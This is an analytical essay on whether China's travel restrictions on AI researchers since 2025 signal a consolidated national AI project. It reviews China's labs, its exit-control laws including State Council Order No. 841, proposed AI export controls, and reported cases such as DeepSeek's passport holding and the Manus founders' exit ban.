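# Travel restrictions and staff movements among Chinese AI researchers as signs of a national AI project

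## What a single national AI project would be, and why staff movements might reveal it

Since early 2025, Chinese authorities and technology companies have reportedly limited foreign travel by senior AI researchers. Early reports concerned DeepSeek, which released the R1 model in January 2025. By October 2026, the limits also covered other private firms and the close relatives of some executives, according to Obozrevatel's *У Китаї ввели обмеження з виїзду за кордон для ШІ-фахівців*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

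The travel restrictions have two obvious explanations. The government may be gathering the country's best researchers into one national project to build the most capable AI systems, roughly as the United States gathered physicists to build the atomic bomb. Or it may be guarding valuable companies against leaks while they keep competing with one another, which would change much less. A national project would put far more computing power behind a single model than any one Chinese company has, and foreign governments would probably treat it as a military matter. So far, the existence of such a project is an inference from the travel reports, most of which rest on anonymous sources, and from other hints.

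### The laboratories

China's strongest models come mostly from private companies. DeepSeek began under High-Flyer, a hedge fund. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, trains the Qwen models, sells cloud computing and designs its own AI chips. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao, and Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, also trains its own models. Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of GLM) are younger and smaller. It is not obvious which company is ahead. *China's Mythos Moment*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, sketches how a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model might appear. It uses a fictional GLM 6 as its example, but adds that the real model could as easily come from Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen or another lab.

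State laboratories are research institutes that central or local government founds, funds or directs. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with money from the city and the science ministry, as Johnson notes in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that could match people across most intellectual work.) The Institute of Automation is older and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research body. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes its work with Huawei and a Wuhan development zone on AI agents that learn by interacting with natural environments. Local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen have set up further laboratories, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), an overview of Chinese industrial policy for AI.

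RAND's analysts credit private firms with most of China's recent progress in AI. If they are right, a national project would need staff from those firms, because expanding the state laboratories would not be enough.

### Three tests

A consolidated national training effort is one AI training project under a single state-directed command, with staff and computing power from several organizations. It has to pass three tests:

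1. **One chain of command.** Someone acting for the state decides which model to train and when, and the heads of the formerly separate laboratories answer to that person. A ministry that publishes targets or vetoes foreign investors falls short of this.
2. **Staff from rival employers.** Researchers from, say, Alibaba and DeepSeek work on the same model under the same managers. A state institute that hires graduates, or shares a professor with a university, falls short.
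3. **Pooled computing power for one model.** Chips that belong to several organizations serve one training programme. They need not stand in one building, since one site can run the main training while another generates data for it.

Mobilization is the state's reassignment of people and resources to such an effort. A project has to meet all the tests at once, because China already has several schemes that nearly meet one test but have little to do with the others. RAND describes a National Integrated Computing Network that would pool capacity across public and private data centres. This resembles the third test, but a shared pool can serve hundreds of customers, each with its own model. In February 2026, Liberal.gr's *Κίνα* reported on a consortium that brings central state-owned enterprises together with private firms, universities and institutes, under the commission that supervises those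 enterprises. Its priorities include data, links to finance and industrial uses of AI, but not a common model. The same commission oversees the China National Data Group, a new state company that, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*, is meant to consolidate national data and get sectors to share it. Data is an input to training, but a government can centralize it while laboratories continue to train their models separately.

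State funding is probably what is most often mistaken for a single national project. A May 2026 article in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), opens by announcing a new phase of consolidation in Chinese AI, but the rest, relayed from Fortune, is about investment. DeepSeek took its first outside money from the government, through the "Big Fund" that China created for its chip industry. PitchBook, a data company, counted more than 140 Chinese AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 a year before 2018. Moonshot and another start-up, StepFun, also raised large sums from a mix of state and private domestic capital. Funding Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek separately keeps three laboratories running, whereas a consolidated effort would have one. Still, a shareholder in several competing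 companies has influence over all of them, which could one day make a merger easier.

Outsiders also mistake security tightening for consolidation. Security tightening means protecting knowledge and people more strictly while laboratories remain separate competitors. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, DeepSeek's model developers had to hand in their passports, and officials in Zhejiang province screened investors before they could meet the company's management. It was unclear whether the company or the government ordered the passport rule. Neither measure makes DeepSeek's researchers work with Alibaba's. Even extreme secrecy would not prove consolidation. In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios, a powerful model never leaves the laboratories and ministries, but a single closely guarded company could produce that outcome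 by itself.

### The industry in 2026

By these tests, China's AI industry in 2026 looks like the opposite of a merged project, at least from outside. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as state direction does. ByteDance cut the price of Doubao by 99 percent in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek made a 75 percent price cut on its V4-Pro model permanent. The firms hire away one another's researchers, sometimes for millions. More than thirty provincial governments back their own favourites, so state money also funds rival firms. Lin does not deny that Beijing has the legal power to compel companies, but argues that it has struggled to coordinate them.

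Later reports fit his account. In August 2026 Semafor's *China’s AI giants target enterprise profits* described Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pursuing business customers while a price war threatened their margins. In October The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry, which it likened to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, were building large models. A government about to merge the leading laboratories would have little reason to welcome new entrants, though it might not have bothered to stop them.

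Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, gives the state a larger role. She takes up an official slogan, that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show, and calls the arrangement "managed pluralism". The state plans and subsidizes the supply of energy, data centres, domestic chips and trained people, and companies compete using these resources. Yu and Lin differ over how firmly Beijing is in control, but both describe AI development as the work of many companies.

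*DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), a weekly digest, relays reports that DeepSeek is raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, another leading laboratory. Nothing in the digest suggests that the two will share a model or management. But investments of this kind could bring two research teams together for ordinary commercial reasons, and to outside observers that might look like mobilization for a national project.

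Analysts also disagree about whether Chinese leaders want AGI, which would be the purpose of a merged project. Johnson holds that AGI is a top-priority project within an increasingly centralized planning apparatus. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and that AGI is not their goal. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but that policymakers and the industry as a whole are more interested in efficiency and adoption. If Chan is right, leaders have little reason to pursue a merger, since many cheap suppliers spread a technology better than one secret laboratory does. If Johnson is right, leaders have a motive, but that alone does not mean they will order a merger.

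### A published picture of the merger

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a careful work of fiction, is the most detailed public description of what consolidation might look like. It follows AI development month by month through an imagined American company and an imagined Chinese one, "DeepCent". Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025 as one of many possible futures. They later stressed that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

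The China chapter describes a gradual process, though people often summarize it as "nationalization in mid-2026". In mid-2026 China's leader "sets in motion" the nationalization of AI research, starting with an immediate mechanism for companies to share information. This escalates over a year until the best researchers have merged into a collective under DeepCent, sharing methods, data and computing power. China builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure housing and offices to which researchers will "eventually relocate". At this point, almost half of China's AI computing power already works for the collective, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone, which holds 40 percent of the national total by February 2027.

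In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that companies at first share only ideas while they finish their existing work. By the end of 2026, the companies share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide tasks among one another's data centres. The project eventually meets all three tests, but its early months would be nearly invisible from outside.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a qualitative analysis from the month AI 2027 was published, found the evidence for such an awakening ambiguous and described private firms as leading development. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, but the grading stops before the China chapter begins.

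Some of the chapter has held up, since a shortage of chips does constrain Chinese laboratories and the state has taken a closer interest in them, but the passage on computing looks wrong so far. In November 2026, after new American rules restricted Chinese access to data centres in third countries, the companies responded separately. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rules would probably affect the timing of its next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba was reviewing its own plans for data centres abroad and had just launched a new flagship model. Its chief executive said that the next Qwen generation was training on the company's in-house chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). These are public statements by companies with their own models and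 schedules, and they are better evidence than most on this subject.

The location of China's computing power also fits poorly with a single national project. An October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited by Hürriyet Daily News, is that overseas data centres will hold roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chips rented in Southeast Asia cannot be housed beside a reactor at Tianwan. The new American rules may shrink the overseas share, and if they push companies back onto scarce domestic chips, the government will find it easier to decide who gets them.

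None of this refutes the part of the scenario about staff. In the scenario, the researchers finish merging around the middle of 2027, and an arrangement for sharing ideas could exist now without anyone abroad knowing. But the order of events differs. The scenario's researchers start living under tight security when they merge, whereas DeepSeek's staff reportedly gave up their passports in early 2025, more than a year before the scenario's merger was due to start.

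### Why look at people

Researchers' movements are more informative than data centres, which look much the same whether they train a national model or serve shopping recommendations. This is because researchers have tacit knowledge, which papers and code do not fully convey. Someone who has trained large models knows which experiments waste chips and what a failing run looks like on its second day. *AI 2027* calls part of this knowledge "research taste", the knack of choosing what to study next. A government that wanted one laboratory to have the combined abilities of five could order the other four to hand over their code, but it would probably need some of their researchers as well.

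This argument is based on how the work is done rather than on measurements, but two facts lend it some support. DeepSeek gives its models away, yet someone wanted to keep its employees in the country, which suggests that the valuable part was not in the published files. Chinese firms also pay heavily for rivals' researchers, although they could read the rivals' papers for free. Both facts have other explanations. Employees know about unreleased work, and officials reportedly also feared that a foreign government might detain executives as bargaining chips.

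The Decoder put DeepSeek's workforce at about 130 in March 2025, with some 200 more at High-Flyer. In a group that small, perhaps a few dozen people matter most to a training run, many of them already named on published papers. If they stopped working for DeepSeek and started working for someone else, colleagues would notice, and outsiders might too.

However, the figure of 130 is old, and a company raising $12 billion has probably grown. Alibaba or ByteDance could lend fifty engineers to a state project without leaving an obvious gap. A merger could also begin without anyone relocating. Lin observes that China's whole frontier AI industry lies within a two-hour flight, so teams could cooperate closely for months from their existing offices. Staff movements are therefore more likely to expose a merger that is well advanced than one that is just starting.

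### What counts as a sign

An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely under one explanation than under another. Suppose you wonder whether the family next door is moving away. Cardboard boxes by their bins are very weak evidence, because anyone who shops online has them too. Two men carrying the sofa out to a removal van is strong evidence, because it is hard to explain otherwise, although the family might just be getting rid of a sofa.

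The comparison you are making is called the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing a sign if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the explanation is false. The ratio is close to one for the boxes and large for the van. You also need the base rate, which is how often something happens in general. Few families move in a given month, so after a weak sign you should still think this family is probably staying. Boxes are a poor sign because they have a high base rate themselves.

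Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers may be weaker evidence of a national project than they first appear. Chinese authorities have for years restricted foreign trips by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies, and sometimes by their families, according to Obozrevatel, citing Bloomberg. Most of those people were never part of a single crash project. Job changes are also common in the AI industry, so a researcher leaving DeepSeek for ByteDance is not unusual. It would be much stronger evidence if thirty researchers from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all began reporting to the same state-appointed director.

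## How China normally controls foreign travel by people with sensitive knowledge

Chinese employers and officials have four main ways to keep someone in the country. An employer can hold the person's passport until it approves a trip (passport safekeeping). It can also require permission before each trip (prior approval), with or without holding the passport. People who leave posts with access to state secrets go through a waiting period, during which they cannot freely travel or change jobs. Finally, a court or government department can issue an exit ban, which forbids a named person from leaving China.

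These restrictions require very different amounts of state involvement, though news reports tend to call them all travel bans. A manager can decide on their own to start collecting employees' passports, but border officers stop someone from leaving only when an authorized body has told them to.

### Passports in the office safe

In a BBC report republished by Capital FM as *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*, a retired civil servant from Anhui province said his workplace made staff hand in their passports around 2018. Anyone who wanted to go abroad had to apply and explain why. Requests to visit relatives were more likely to succeed than requests for holidays, and the employer rejected some requests. His former employer still has his passport. A 32-year-old at a state financial institution in Beijing described the same process and said managers had told staff orally that "sensitive"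 countries such as Japan were off limits.

The retired man thought that the rule mainly stopped corrupt officials from fleeing or moving assets abroad, and that it might also protect state secrets when applied to senior people. If he is right, the practice had little to do with technology at first.

For people in public jobs, the legal basis for travel controls is a body of rules on supervising officials. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), a client note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that public officials include civil servants, managers of state companies, and people who manage public schools, hospitals and research institutes. Whether someone counts depends on their actual duties as well as the type of employer. The head of a state laboratory probably counts, while an engineer at a private company does not.

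For an official who travels without the employer's approval, or whose employer never returned the passport, the problem is usually one of internal discipline. According to the lawyers, border officers can enforce a travel restriction only after an authorized body has decided on it and notified the immigration service. That body can restrict travel even if the employer has approved it.

Judging by the retired man's case, there is little remedy, though staff of private companies are in a slightly different position. China's Passport Law forbids any organization or individual to hold a passport unlawfully, and it lets courts, police and a few other authorities seize one in connection with a case. An engineer who handed over a passport at a private employer's request might therefore have a legal complaint against the employer, but could lose the job for making it.

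### Classified posts and the wait after leaving them

The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China's legislature revised in February 2024, has stricter rules for classified personnel, the people whose posts give them access to state secrets. Employers sort these people into three grades by how much secret material they handle, vet them, and have them sign a secrecy pledge. Each foreign trip needs approval from the responsible authorities, who must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major harm to national interests.

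The waiting period begins when a classified employee resigns or retires. The person returns any secret material and, until the period ends, cannot take a job or go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules. The law provides for compensation when secrecy limits someone's rights, but has no special procedure for appealing a refused trip.

Since March 2026, officials in Xinjiang who leave posts with access to classified information have faced waiting periods during which they cannot travel abroad, for life if necessary, according to the Human Rights Foundation's statement *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026). This is a regional rule for officials in the most tightly policed part of the country, so it is weak evidence of what an engineer in Hangzhou would face.

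It would matter a great deal if these rules applied to the leading private laboratories. A company's unreleased model is normally a trade secret, and it becomes a state secret only if the government classifies it. Companies that do classified work for the government have classified posts, so some staff of a large cloud company could hold one without outsiders knowing. But if a whole model-training team held classified posts, the state would be treating the model as a state secret, which would be much closer to a national project than holding employees' passports is. The waiting period would also make it slower for rival firms to hire each other's researchers.

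### Exit bans under the 2012 law

China's legislature passed the Exit and Entry Administration Law in June 2012, and it took effect in July 2013, according to *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), a copy kept by the CECC, a US congressional commission. Article 12 lists the citizens who may not leave the country, and most of the categories are routine: people without valid documents, criminal suspects, convicts still serving a sentence, parties to an unfinished civil case whom a court has ordered to stay, and people with recent border offences.

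The fifth item is much broader. It covers citizens who "may endanger national security and interests", if a department of the State Council, China's cabinet, decides that they may not leave. The person need not have broken any law. A sixth item allows further grounds set by other laws and administrative regulations, so the State Council can add grounds by issuing a regulation, as it did in 2026.

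### Order No. 841

Premier Li Qiang very probably signed State Council Order No. 841, the 19-article Regulation on Exit and Entry Administration, on 22 July, the government published it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), published on 31 July, reported that Li had signed the order but did not say when. *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (Mok, 2026) dates the promulgation to 22 July, and lawyers at the American firm Greenberg Traurig, writing in National Law Review, give the same date of issue. Such a gap between signing and publication is normal. Li signed Order No. 837, on outbound investment, on 5 May, and officials took questions about it on 1 June, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026).

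Four articles of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* matter for researchers. Sinocism (2026) has the Chinese text beside an English translation.

**Article 2** covers dangerous destinations. Ministries and embassies publish safety warnings, and immigration officers remind travellers of them. For the most dangerous places, officers "shall, when necessary, dissuade" travellers from going. This is weaker than a ban, and the article sets no penalty for someone who goes anyway. It could still affect researchers, depending on which countries the government considers dangerous. Asia Times (2026) gave Japan as an example of a "high-risk" destination.

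Article 3 requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons for their trips. Officers can ask for documents and electronic data, and can refuse travel documents or departure to anyone who makes a false statement. A researcher who tells the authorities she is going on holiday and then interviews at a laboratory in California gives them a reason to stop her next time, even if she shared no technology. Anyone who writes an invitation letter is also responsible for its truth. According to lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, the fine for a false letter is 5,000 to 10,000 yuan for an individual and 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for an organization.

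Article 4 contains the exit bans. It first covers passport fraud and illegal border crossing, which have little to do with researchers, and then sets out two grounds that are easy to confuse.

- **Unlawful acts abroad.** If a citizen does something unlawful abroad that endangers national security and interests, a State Council department can bar the person from leaving again for six months to three years, counted from the return to China. The government of the person's home province can do the same once diplomats or similar bodies have verified the facts.
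- **Technology violations.** If a citizen violates the rules on export control or on importing and exporting technology, and this may endanger industrial or technological security, the Commerce Ministry or another State Council department can bar the person from leaving. No term applies. 宋 and 管 point out that the article sets no fixed period for these cases, and Greenberg Traurig's lawyers add that the government has issued no implementing rules. A ban could presumably last until the department lifts it.

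Provincial governments cannot punish technology violations by banning people from leaving China, so the Zhejiang officials who reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors would need the central government to impose such a ban.

The technology ground requires a violation, which the BBC's summary of the rule leaves out. The summary says the rule applies to anyone whom the authorities consider a threat to industrial or technological security, which would cover far more people. Still, the condition may be a weak safeguard. The passport-fraud ground applies only after someone has received a penalty of administrative detention, but the technology ground mentions no earlier penalty or judgment. The department that wants the ban probably also decides whether a violation took place.

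A conversation can be enough to violate China's export controls. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers citizens who supply controlled items, including technical data, to foreign organizations or individuals. Article 13 of Order No. 837 forbids the transfer of prohibited technology by posting technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training. *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (陈, 段 and 解, 2026), another Han Kun note, connects this article with the new exit bans. 宋 and 管 tell companies to check cloud drives, remote access, spoken explanations and the devices travellers carry.

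Article 6 requires the authority that decides on an exit ban to inform the immigration service and to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to challenge it. The person can then sue or seek administrative reconsideration, which is a review within the government, within set time limits. But the authority may withhold notice from the person if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. An AI engineer's case could easily fall under that exception, and a ban is hard to challenge without knowing the reason for it. According to the BBC, citizens cannot look up their own status, and most find out when they apply for documents or try to leave.

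### Can Article 4 support a list of AI staff?

Press reports say some AI researchers and executives are on approval lists and need permission before each trip because of their work. Article 4 does not seem to allow this. 宋 and 管 conclude, in both the Chinese and English (Mondaq, 2026) versions of their note, that the authorities cannot use it to bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers likewise find no direct restriction on foreign travel by researchers or engineers.

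CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organization that specializes in export controls, reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no particular export rule has been broken. It mentions the reported exit ban on the head of the start-up Manus. The Chinese text fits the Han Kun reading better, since the technology ground requires a violation. But the difference may matter little in practice, because Article 12 of the 2012 law already gives State Council departments the broader power.

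That makes Article 12 an obvious candidate for the legal basis of the lists. However, it covers decisions about individuals and does not set up a system of permissions. Officials could still use it as a threat to enforce such a system. A researcher who ignored an informal request to ask before travelling could learn at the airport that they were banned from leaving.

Under the State Secrets Law, whether someone needs permission to travel abroad depends on their post, and the reported lists seem to work the same way. The law would apply to the researchers only if their posts were classified, and there is no public evidence that this has happened at DeepSeek or Alibaba. The rules for public officials fit managers at state laboratories, and professors who also run a department, better than they fit the staff of private companies.

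A company could also be applying its own rule, perhaps because an official asked it to. Han Kun's lawyers advise clients to distinguish between core technical staff, people on sensitive projects and ordinary business travellers, and to review trips before departure. They list AI among the fields that need particular attention. So a company's legal department could first draw up a list of people who need approval to comply with export controls, without any plan for a national project.

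The lists may instead have no sound legal basis. Human Rights Watch (2025) described places in China where local officials seemed to restrict residents' passports solely because other residents had emigrated "illegally".

Private laboratories most likely restrict travel through a company rule that officials requested and could back up with Article 12, though this is a guess based on the fact that such a rule would need no published decision. No list of names, or order creating one, appears to be public. It is also unclear which agency keeps the names, whether refusals come in writing and what law they cite. The reported limits on relatives are even harder to explain, because Article 4 concerns a citizen's own conduct and so could not keep a researcher's husband or daughter in China merely because of the relationship.

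### The October 2026 export-control proposal

Article 4 could soon apply to more AI researchers without being reworded, because its technology ground depends on what the export rules cover. Those rules include the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which bans some technologies from leaving China and requires a licence to export others.

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 14 of them prohibitions and 26 restrictions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Twenty-three concern AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report, lists large language models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters, and says the controls would extend to the weights and source code of sufficiently capable products.

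The restriction on large models would apply to the core technology of models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A model would also have to have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are both large enough. Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so more models would meet the size threshold each year if it stayed the same.

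China would ban the export of some technologies outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

Suppose an Alibaba engineer visits a start-up in Singapore and explains how her team trained an unreleased model. At present it may be debatable whether she has exported a controlled technology, although China added some algorithms to the catalogue in 2020. If the new entry takes effect and covers her model and the methods she described, explaining them without a licence would be a violation. The Commerce Ministry could then bar her from leaving China again if it judged that she might have endangered technological security. Working on the model would still not be a violation,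 so the proposal would not make Article 4 a basis for approval lists, though it would give companies more reason to keep their own.

The proposed controls have large exemptions. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who said the controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that foreign customers could still use covered models through programming interfaces. An engineer could therefore discuss a published DeepSeek model quite freely but would have to be careful about an unpublished one.

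The spokesperson cited safety, saying non-state actors could use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by Bloomberg, stressed commercial advantage, saying that Beijing is controlling technologies in which China has a growing edge. Either motive could apply if the companies stayed separate, and the licensing system is designed for companies that keep selling technology abroad.

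The ministries allowed a month for comments, so they could not have adopted the list before mid-November, and it is unconfirmed whether they have adopted it since. One part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including deals already under way. They must register before selling or licensing the technology abroad, passing control of it to a foreign owner, or doing anything else that the Commerce Ministry later specifies. A researcher's trip does not by itself require registration, though the ministry could later add such trips.

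### Who else lives under these controls

Travel limits are common outside AI, and they extend beyond the nuclear scientists, professors and state-company managers Bloomberg mentioned. The two people the BBC interviewed held much more junior posts. In October 2024 the Financial Times reported that local authorities were collecting the passports of schoolteachers, who presumably know little about state secrets.

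Rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, are the closest parallel to AI. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that the Commerce Ministry had asked rare-earth companies for lists of employees with technical expertise, so that it could keep them from taking secrets abroad. The ministry apparently wanted to protect an industry that China dominates. The state had already merged several large producers into one group in 2021, which complicates the comparison. But travel controls can exist without such mergers, since teachers also gave up their passports and their schools were not merged.

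Courts use exit bans on a far larger scale. The rights group Safeguard Defenders told the BBC that China's supreme court database had 89 records mentioning exit bans in 2016 and 188,760 in 2025. The share of civil verdicts that dealt with them rose from about 0.23 percent in 2019 to 7.3 percent in 2025. A record can mention a ban without imposing one, and courts withhold a growing number of judgments, so these figures are better evidence that bans are increasing than of how many there are. They also cover only court cases, so they may miss scientists whom a ministry bars from leaving on security grounds.

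No comparable figures seem to exist for scientists. Song (2022), in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China*, describes scholarship on Chinese exit rules as scarce and mostly about bans on people who already hold valid passports. The fraction of Chinese researchers in sensitive fields who need permission to travel is therefore unknown. Still, the examples suggest that once officials decided AI was sensitive, they were likely to restrict travel by AI staff, whether or not they also planned to merge the laboratories.

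### Assurances and objections

The authorities have said that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. In a machine translation of the ministries' questions and answers on Webull, an investment site, they explain that some citizens fall for scams or join illegal gambling operations abroad, while others illegally transfer technology after leaving.

The Cyberspace Administration, which polices online discussion, said the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities and do not affect citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

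Piyao, the government's rumour-refuting platform, gave a similar assurance, but added that the rules were a precaution against "individuals with unusual travel patterns". Article 4 does not list unusual travel as a ground. An AI researcher who flies to California four times a year has an unusual travel pattern by most Chinese standards, so the statement may offer such researchers little reassurance.

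Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), a statement issued the day after the order took effect, objects that the order gives administrative authorities more discretion to bar people arbitrarily from leaving, in violation of the internationally protected right to leave a country. According to IANS's *China's new decree imposing exit restrictions on nationals, foreigners sparks concern*, the group holds that a restriction must be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. An export-control ban with no fixed term and no notice would have trouble meeting that test. Amnesty International (2026) criticizes the order's broad notions of "national security" and "national interests", its reach to conduct outside China, and the power to withhold reasons.

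Tom Kellogg, who directs the Center for Asian Law at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the restrictions were "deeply concerning" and reflected growing ideological control under Xi Jinping. If he is right, some of the pressure on AI researchers comes from a general tightening of control that also affects lawyers and activists.

Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch also expects more self-censorship among people who fear losing the ability to travel. This would be hard to measure among AI researchers, because someone who stops applying to foreign conferences never receives a refusal that a journalist could report.

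## Travel limits reported for AI staff since 2025

Most public information about travel limits on Chinese AI staff comes from five news reports published by The Wall Street Journal, The Information, the Financial Times and Bloomberg between February 2025 and September 2026. According to the first, officials advised people not to visit the United States. According to the last, the spouses and children of some executives needed permission even for short trips abroad. The reports rely on anonymous sources.

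### Advice to avoid the United States

On 28 February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, summarized the article for Reuters. The advice also went to executives in other sensitive industries, such as robotics, and covered travel to American allies, unless a trip was absolutely necessary. Asia Business Daily reported in *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* that the advice came from authorities in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based.

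Travel was not banned outright, but executives who went despite the advice had to report their plans before leaving and, once back, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. The reporting requirement probably mattered more than the advice, because it gave officials a chance to object before a trip and a record of foreign contacts after it.

It is hard to tell how firm the advice was. Timsina writes that authorities were "instructing" people, while The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* says they were "advising" them. Officials in three places may also have worded it differently. An executive whose company needs the goodwill of local officials might not see much difference between advice and an instruction.

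The Journal gave two examples. In 2024, the founder of a major AI start-up, whom it did not name, cancelled a trip to the United States on instructions from Beijing. Officials were therefore already intervening in some trips before DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese AI famous. The other example is DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Asia Business Daily presents his absence as a result of the official advice, but Timsina reports only that he declined. Liang's company had become world-famous three weeks earlier, and he could have had other reasons to stay at home.

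Officials seem to have accepted some contact with foreigners. The Decoder notes that Foreign Minister Wang Yi still welcomed participants from around the world to China's own AI summit that summer. But officials also wanted loyalty from the industry. According to Nover (2025), Xi Jinping met technology leaders in February and urged them to keep a "sense of national duty".

The summaries do not give the number of people who received the advice or any penalty for ignoring it. China's State Council Information Office did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

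### Passports at DeepSeek

In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key DeepSeek employees, especially those in research and development. These employees could not leave the country without approval, according to NDTV's account of the article. This is the earliest report of a leading private laboratory holding its employees' passports.

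Accounts differ on who was behind the travel limits at DeepSeek. NDTV writes that the government had tightened its rules for the company, but The Decoder says nobody had confirmed whether they came from DeepSeek's management or the state. The number of employees affected was also unclear.

There is some reason to suspect that the state was involved. Holding researchers' passports makes it harder for them to go abroad, which is what officials were worried about, but it does not stop them from leaving High-Flyer for a Chinese rival such as ByteDance, which the company would also have to worry about. The Information also reported that the government had a direct role in deciding who could invest in DeepSeek. But this evidence is circumstantial. High-Flyer may have had other ways to keep people from joining Chinese rivals, such as contracts and pay, and may have wanted a separate safeguard against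 foreign ones.

NDTV also cites Kylie Robison, a reporter at The Verge, whose three unnamed sources said the purpose was to prevent the disclosure of confidential data, including trade secrets or even state secrets. These may be the same people who spoke to The Information. They were probably using "state secrets" loosely. If they meant it in the legal sense, the government had classified some of DeepSeek's work, which would be much more significant than the travel limits.

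### The Manus founders

The Financial Times report of March 2026 concerned two men and a single deal by Meta, the owner of Facebook, to buy the company Manus. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little supervision, and relies on other companies' large models. Its founders launched it from Beijing in March 2025 and moved the headquarters to Singapore that July. In December, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

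In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Both men were based in Singapore, so the ban kept them from their headquarters. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel within China.

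According to Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*, three people described the meeting to the Financial Times, and two of them said that officials had imposed the exit ban.

According to Fortune (2026), Beijing routinely imposes exit bans like this one on people who may face an investigation. Officials must have used an older power than Order No. 841, which took effect only in September.

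On 27 April the NDRC announced that China's foreign-investment review office had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, documents the order, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson's defence of such reviews as lawful, and Manus's later statement, but does not mention the exit bans.

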